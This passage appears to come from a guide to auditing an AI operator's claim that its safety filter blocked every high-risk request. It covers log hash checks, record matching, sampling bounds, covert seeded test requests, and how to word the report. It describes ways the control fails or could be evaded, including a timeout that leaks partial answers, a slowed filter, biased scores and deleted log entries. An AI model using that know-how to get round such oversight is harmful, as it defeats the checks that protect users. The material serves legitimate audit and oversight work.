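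The auditor will probably need a machine-learning specialist to rebuild and run the filter. ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to assess an outside expert's competence and objectivity, and to ask about interests and relationships that could threaten that objectivity. Amendments from the IAASB (2026), which arose from an ethics project on using outside experts, apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

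### Checking the chain and matching the records

The operator started a new log on 1 July, and the auditor has received 92 checkpoints, one for each evening. A program recomputes the hashes from the log, and they match the signed value in every checkpoint, the last of which covers 39,999,100 entries. So nobody has changed an entry since the first checkpoint that covered it. The checkpoint for 14 August arrived five hours late, so somebody could have changed that day's entries undetected for five hours longer than usual.

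The program then matches the log with the gateway's record in both directions, using the hash and time of each request. Every decision in the log has a counterpart at the gateway, so the operator hasn't added invented requests to the log. But 900 requests at the gateway have no decision in the log. Comparing only the totals would also show a difference of 900, but it couldn't distinguish this log from one that lacked 5,000 real requests and contained 4,100 invented ones.

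The search for missing decisions follows PCAOB's sampling standard, which suggests starting from shipping documents to find sales that a company didn't record.

ISAE 3000 requires auditors to resolve conflicts between two sources, so the auditor investigates the 900 requests. Of these, 840 arrived on 14 August in just under three minutes, while the log server was restarting. The filter kept running but couldn't record its decisions. Because the auditor matches the records every day, the operator still has the text of these requests. The auditor checks each text against the gateway's hash, so that the operator can't substitute a milder one, and runs the approved filter on all 840. They all score below 0.80, so they don't contradict the claim. The gap is still a failure of record keeping, which Zhao and colleagues would have the auditor report separately from the verdict.

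The other 60 requests are scattered over the quarter, and the operator has neither a decision nor the text for any of them. The gateway's records show that all 60 users received something longer than the standard refusal. The auditor has to call these 60 undecidable, because the losses may not be random. If they were, the chance that the 60 include even one request scoring 0.80 or more would be only 3%, since about one request in 2,000 scores that high. But a fault that crashes the logging program on certain dangerous requests would leave the same pattern, and so would an engineer who removed embarrassing decisions before the evening checkpoint.

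The gateway covers only the public interface, so the auditor also looks for other routes to the model. The model starts answering every request while the filter is still scoring it, and the application holds the text back until the score arrives. The cloud provider separately counts calls to the model, and that count is also 40,000,000. A bulk interface leading straight to the same model servers would have raised that count. A copy of the model at another provider would not appear in either count.

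### Comparing policy versions

Each log entry includes a hash of the policy version applied. The auditor compares these hashes with those of the approved versions, which the operator had to send in advance so that it couldn't approve a change retroactively. Version 4 was in force from 1 July until 18 August, when version 5 replaced it with a newer scoring model. Both versions use a blocking threshold of 0.80.

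One of the filter's twelve servers failed to restart after the change and kept using version 4 for another nine hours, making about 13,600 decisions. The auditor reruns them all with version 5 and finds two requests that would have scored above 0.80 but received an answer because version 4 had scored them lower. The claim is still literally true because it concerns the scores the filter actually gave. But the operator didn't apply its approved policy to these two requests.

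A version history like this can reduce testing. Under AS 2201, auditors can rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if they verify that the control hasn't changed since and that the company's procedures for changing programs work. According to the standard, a program may also depend on separate data, such as a table of interest rates. The filter's hash must therefore cover the threshold and the scoring model as well as the code. Even then, a test of version 4 is no evidence about version 5, so the auditor has to test both.

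### Rerunning the filter

Under AS 2201, auditors have to test a control directly and can't infer that it works from the absence of detected errors. By that standard, a quarter in which no dangerous answer came to light doesn't show that the safety control worked. The standard ranks four kinds of test by the evidence they ordinarily provide, from least to most: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and reperformance, in which the auditor carries out the control again and compares the results.

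The auditor reperforms the filter's check by running the approved version on the stored text of a request and comparing the result with the logged score. A match is also evidence that the policy hash in the log is correct, because if the operator had recorded the hash of version 5 while running another program, the scores would usually differ.

Suppose the filter decides wrongly on a share p of requests. The chance that n randomly chosen requests all turn out right is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The auditor wants the highest p at which such a clean sample would still occur one time in 20, so

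(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Random requests tested, no failures | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows among 20,000 requests | Failures this allows among 40 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 970 | 1.9 million |
| 300 | 1.0% | 200 | 400,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 40,000 |

The first row matches an example in PCAOB's sampling standard, where 60 items without a deviation are enough for an auditor who can tolerate a deviation rate of 5%. That may be reasonable for payment approvals, because a missing signature doesn't necessarily mean the payment was wrong. But if 60 of the 20,000 high-scoring requests were sampled and none had a forbidden answer, there could still be about 970 forbidden answers among the 20,000, and a clean sample of 3,000 could still miss 20. The best estimate after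 a clean sample is zero, but sampling can't show that the filter blocked every request.

The auditor doesn't need to sample the 20,000, because a program can check what happened to each of them. Sampling is more useful for the 39,979,100 decisions with a recorded score below 0.80, where a scoring fault could go unnoticed, but it provides weaker evidence than a full check. Even if a sample of 3,000 contained no errors, there could still be about 40,000 requests that should have scored 0.80 or more, twice as many as the filter blocked all quarter. Reducing that number to 20 would take an error-free sample of about six million.

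The auditor can improve on this by checking the decisions most likely to be wrong. Auditors of account balances examine some items in full because they can't accept the risk of sampling them. Here the auditor reruns all 5,200 decisions with a score of exactly zero, the typical sign of a timeout. The requests are blank or nearly blank, so the scores were right.

### Deleted texts and scores that don't repeat

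The operator's 30-day limit on keeping texts protects its users but makes reperformance harder. An auditor who arrived on 1 October and drew a sample from the whole quarter would find about two thirds of the sampled texts gone. Under PCAOB standards, the auditor would ordinarily count each missing text as a deviation, and the filter would fail the test.

The auditor instead selects about 33 requests each day after receiving the evening's checkpoint, when the operator can no longer adjust the entries to suit the selection. Over the quarter this produces a sample of 3,000, of which six are still missing because users deleted their conversations on the same day. The other 2,994 all score below 0.80 again. If the six count as deviations, the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.4%, which would allow for about 158,000 wrong scores. Counting them is probably too harsh on the operator, since people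 delete conversations for many reasons. But if missing texts didn't count, an operator could improve its result by deleting texts that would reveal wrong scores.

Rerunning the filter on all 40 million requests would be better than checking a sample. If the filter takes 20 milliseconds per request, one processor could do this in a little over nine days. Financial auditors rarely examine every item because it costs too much, but rerunning software can cost less than resolving disputes about a sample. The program could run each day on a machine at the operator's site that only the auditor controls, and report only the mismatches, so nobody outside the company would need to read the other texts. In this audit, the operator agreed only to the sample.

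The second record should not create a new privacy problem. Zhao and colleagues recommend that it keep only the fields the decision rule needs, so the gateway stores hashes instead of texts.

Some filters also don't always give the same request exactly the same score. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order depending on what else it is processing, which changes the rounding. The auditor has to measure this variation before the test begins, because the operator could otherwise dismiss any mismatch as noise. Ten runs of the same 1,000 requests show differences of up to 0.006, so the auditor and operator agree to accept differences of up to 0.01.

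An operator could abuse this allowance by recording every score slightly too low, such as 0.797 instead of 0.804. Each score would pass the comparison, but all the errors would be in the same direction. To check for this, the auditor reruns 400 requests with recorded scores between 0.79 and 0.80. If the differences are only random noise, about 200 should score higher than recorded and 200 lower, give or take 20. The auditor finds 207 higher and 193 lower, which shows no sign of this bias.

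### Tracing blocks to what users received

The log shows "blocked" for all 20,000 high-scoring requests. To check that these blocks took effect, the auditor compares each one with the gateway's record of what the operator sent back. For 19,997 requests, the recorded hash matches that of the standard refusal. For the other three, the gateway recorded one or two sentences of an answer, followed by the refusal.

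The cause was a time limit. If a score took longer than two seconds, the application released the first words so that the user wouldn't think it had crashed. When the score arrived, the application cut the answer off. The filter's log is correct in all three cases, and checking it would not have revealed the problem.

Under the PCAOB's definitions, the time limit is a deficiency in the control's design rather than its operation. The leak will happen again whenever the filter is slow, so the deficiency is more serious than three isolated accidents. An attacker who found a way to slow the filter could exploit the time limit.

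If the auditor had sampled 3,000 of the 20,000, the sample would have had only a 39% chance of including any of the three. Most such audits would have reported a clean result and an upper bound of 0.1%. The claim would still have been false, even though the bound was correct (three in 20,000 is 0.015%).

### Sending seeded requests

The tests so far rely on records that somebody else wrote. A seeded request is a test case that the auditor plants, so the auditor sees the answer directly. It resembles a *walkthrough*, in which an auditor follows one transaction through a company's systems until it appears in the books, except that the staff don't know about it. The closest support in AS 2201 is a rule that auditors should vary their tests from year to year to make them less predictable. This rule justifies surprise but doesn't explicitly cover planting test cases, so the operator and the auditor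 agree on them in the contract. The operator's lawyers know about the plan, but the team that runs the filter doesn't.

The auditor prepares 300 requests by rewording ones that the filter blocked in earlier quarters. Each scores at least 0.85 on the auditor's own copy of the filter, so the filter should clearly block it. The filter blocks all 300, and every one appears in both the log and the gateway's record. The gateway's record of what it sent back also matches what the auditor received. This checks the accuracy of the cloud provider's record, which the auditor had assumed in the matching and tracing.

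Seeded requests are much less reliable at finding short outages. The quarter has 92 days, or 2,208 hours, so a request at a random time has a chance of 6 in 2,208 of falling within a six-hour outage. The chance that at least one of 300 does is

1 − (1 − 6/2,208)<sup>300</sup> ≈ 56%

Reaching 95% takes about 1,100 requests. During such an outage, about 54 real high-scoring requests would arrive with no working filter in place.

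The auditor could raise the chance of detection to 82% by sending the same 300 requests exactly 7.4 hours apart, but somebody at the operator might notice the pattern. Sending one request at a random moment in each of 300 equal slots would raise it to about 72%. Seeded requests matter most for failures that leave the log looking normal. Even if all 300 come back clean, such a failure could still have left the filter off for about 22 hours in total.

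To keep the operator from recognizing the seeded requests, the auditor spreads them over 60 ordinary paid accounts, five to each, and surrounds them with everyday questions. The seeded requests make up 1.5% of all high-scoring requests, so their number doesn't stand out.

To find out whether this worked, the auditor mixes the 300 with 300 real blocked requests and hires outside specialists to sort them. The specialists get 53% right, hardly better than guessing. This doesn't prove that the operator's staff couldn't recognize the 300, because the staff may have information the specialists lack, such as payment details. The auditor also compares how quickly the filter handled the two groups and which servers processed them, and finds no difference.

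### Errors that leave the claim true

The word "failure" can refer to several different errors, only one of which makes this claim false.

| What happened | Is the claim still true? | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The filter scored a request 0.91, and the user received an answer | No | Tracing, seeded requests |
| The filter scored a dangerous request 0.60, and the user received an answer | Yes | A separate test with known dangerous requests |
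| The filter scored a harmless request 0.85 and blocked it | Yes | A separate test with known harmless requests |
| The filter scored a request 0.60 and blocked it anyway | Yes, but it broke its own policy | A program that reads the log |

Reperformance shows that the filter was consistent, but it can't find the second or third error, because the approved filter would give the same wrong score again.

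The auditor also runs a separate accuracy test with 200 dangerous requests in disguised wording, without checking their scores beforehand. The filter scores 38 of them below 0.80, so the model answers them. The miss rate is 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 25%. This rate applies only to disguises of this kind, and real attackers may be better or worse at disguising requests.

The 38 answers probably matter more for public safety than anything else in the audit, but the auditor has to report them without making them look like enforcement failures. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor can put them in an *Other Matter* paragraph, which is for information that is relevant to readers but doesn't change the conclusion.

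### The findings and the wording of the report

ISAE 3000 allows an auditor to reach separate conclusions on different aspects of a statement, each with its own level of assurance. The auditor makes these findings on the five parts of the claim.

| Part of the claim | Finding |
|---|---|
| The approved version was in force | True except on one of twelve servers, which used the old version for nine hours; the approved version would have blocked two more requests |
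| Every request passed through the filter | Supported for 39,999,100 requests; undecidable for 60; no logged decision for the other 840, which score below 0.80 when rerun |
| The filter decided as specified | No wrong decision in 2,994 reruns, with six texts missing; up to 0.4% of the low scores could still be wrong |
| The decision took effect | Contradicted by three requests, which received part of an answer |
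| The record shows all of this | Contradicted; the log lacks 900 decisions, and only the gateway's record revealed the three partial answers |

Under Zhao and colleagues' rule, the overall verdict is that the claim is contradicted. They stress that their verdicts are not professional assurance opinions, and the professional version sounds milder. Under IAASB's standard, an auditor can give a *qualified* conclusion, worded as "except for" the problem, unless the problem is material and pervasive enough to require an adverse one. Three partial answers with one known cause would probably lead to a qualified conclusion. A hurried reader could easily mistake that for a pass, so the report should begin with the verdict, which might read as follows:

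> The operator's claim is false as stated, because three requests that the filter scored at 0.80 or above received part of an answer before the refusal. In our opinion, users received only the standard refusal for every request through the public interface that the filter scored at 0.80 or above from 1 July to 30 September, except for these three requests and the possible effect of 60 requests whose scores we could not establish. We also reran the filter on 2,994 randomly chosen requests with lower recorded scores. Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that these scores are materially wrong. This conclusion gives substantially less assurance than our opinion.

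The second paragraph gives *reasonable assurance*, which ISAE 3000 requires auditors to express as a positive statement. It describes both the known failures and the gap in the evidence, because mentioning only the gap would hide the failures. The third paragraph gives *limited assurance*, where auditors state only whether they noticed a problem, because a sample of this size can't justify more.

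The report should also state the audit's limits: the 60 missing texts, the reliance on the cloud provider and the possibility of a copy of the model elsewhere. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that findings list the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For this filter, one condition would be that version 5 is still running. If the operator installs version 6 on 2 October, the report remains valid for the audited quarter but provides little evidence about the filter customers are now using.

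The operator could then correct its claim by disclosing the three partial answers and the 60 undecidable requests. If it had given the auditor access only to its own log, the auditor could have confirmed all 92 checkpoints but would have had to *disclaim* a conclusion, which means stating that the evidence isn't sufficient for one. PCAOB's rules for audits of internal control would also keep the operator from advertising the successful hash checks. Under those rules, an auditor who disclaims an opinion should not list the procedures performed, because the list could overshadow the disclaimer.
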